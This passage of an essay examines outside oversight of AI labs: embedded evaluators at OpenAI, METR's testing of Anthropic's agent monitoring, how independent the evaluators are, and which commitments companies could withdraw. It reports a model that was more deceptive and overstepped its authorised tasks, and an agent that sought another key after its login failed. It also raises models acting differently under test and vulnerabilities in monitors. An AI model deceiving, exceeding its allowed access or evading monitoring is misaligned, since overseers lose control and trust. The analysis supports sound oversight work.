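Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions on Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of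 the agreement.

Critics think the access is too narrow to count as real access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. At Apollo, staff outside an approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with the assessors until Apollo has informed OpenAI. These limits matter because assessors often do not know what to ask about until an employee mentions it. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

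Mowshowitz takes a middle position that seems about right. OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily, and their work looks valuable, but the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work. The promise shrank in about two months, while the incident that prompted it was still recent.

Outside testing has exposed weaknesses in monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found more. METR also published a proposal for assessing such systems that month, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another round of testing. Publicity probably wasn't the companies'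 only reason for allowing these tests, since the results were likely to be embarrassing.

These arrangements mostly concern models in training and agents that the AI companies use themselves. An assessor at OpenAI won't examine the approval records of a shop's refund agent. The assessors can help customers indirectly by finding out whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, or whether its reasoning is still worth monitoring. But the twelve agents in the Index without proper usage monitoring would still lack it.

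### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement over the warning threshold. That disagreement counts against the suggestion that METR would simply approve whatever Anthropic did. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

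Cotra worries that even perfectly independent evaluators would lack a standard to apply, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's safety tests because its training taught it to. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that more people can debate what it means. Anthropic answers that some of this information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that trusted evaluators can provide outside scrutiny without making it public.

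Cotra's objection is weaker for the records in the earlier cases, because evaluators can check without a theory of machine intentions whether a log has an approval field or whether an agent signs its requests. They could start auditing these features now, and the Index's 45 fields would make a reasonable first checklist.

### Safety standards that companies set for themselves

Companies have also accepted some direct costs. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The limits a deployer sets for an agent are harder to rely on if the model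 tends to overstep them.

Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so doing so is better evidence of good intentions than a statement of principles. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do in the future. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It could hold back another model next year or lower the standard if a rival moved ahead.

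Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in the same month. According to the education technology magazine *THE Journal*, the code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. PocketOS's agent would have broken such a code when it looked for another key after its own login failed. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027, though the code would still be a written rule rather than an enforced limit.

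### Who could withdraw these commitments

| Commitment | What holds the company to it | Who could end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's access for METR | A public promise that Anthropic made on its own | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Agreements with the four groups | OpenAI, by not renewing them |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A pledge by the companies that signed to work with outside evaluators | Each company has room to decide how much access is enough |
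| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own rules on safeguards | Anthropic, by revising it |
| OpenAI's standards for releasing a model | OpenAI's internal procedures | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's code of conduct | Nothing yet, since it is a draft | Microsoft |
| The AI Act's logging duty, from December 2027 | Law | EU legislators |

OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which shows that the Accord requires far less than Altman promised.

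A company that can revise its own rules may strengthen them. Anthropic's April 2026 change to its scaling policy gave an independent governance body a larger role in outside reviews, according to Signal and Syntax's *AI Safety Verified*. Companies also need some freedom to revise, because a test that made sense for last year's models may be useless for the next ones. But outsiders cannot tell in advance whether a revision will strengthen or weaken the rules. If a developer had to announce six months ahead that it planned to stop recording approvals or to adopt latent reasoning, its customers and regulators would have time to object.

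Customers can make some promises binding by putting them in a contract. A bank could require its supplier to keep approval records for five years, to give notice before changing what the agent logs, and to let an auditor test the stop control once a year. If the supplier broke these terms, the bank could sue or switch suppliers. Smaller customers usually have to accept standard terms, and the people an agent emails have no contract with the supplier. Some outsiders do have bargaining power. A payment company could refuse unsigned requests from agents, which would give every developer that wanted its agent to spend money a commercial reason to add signatures.
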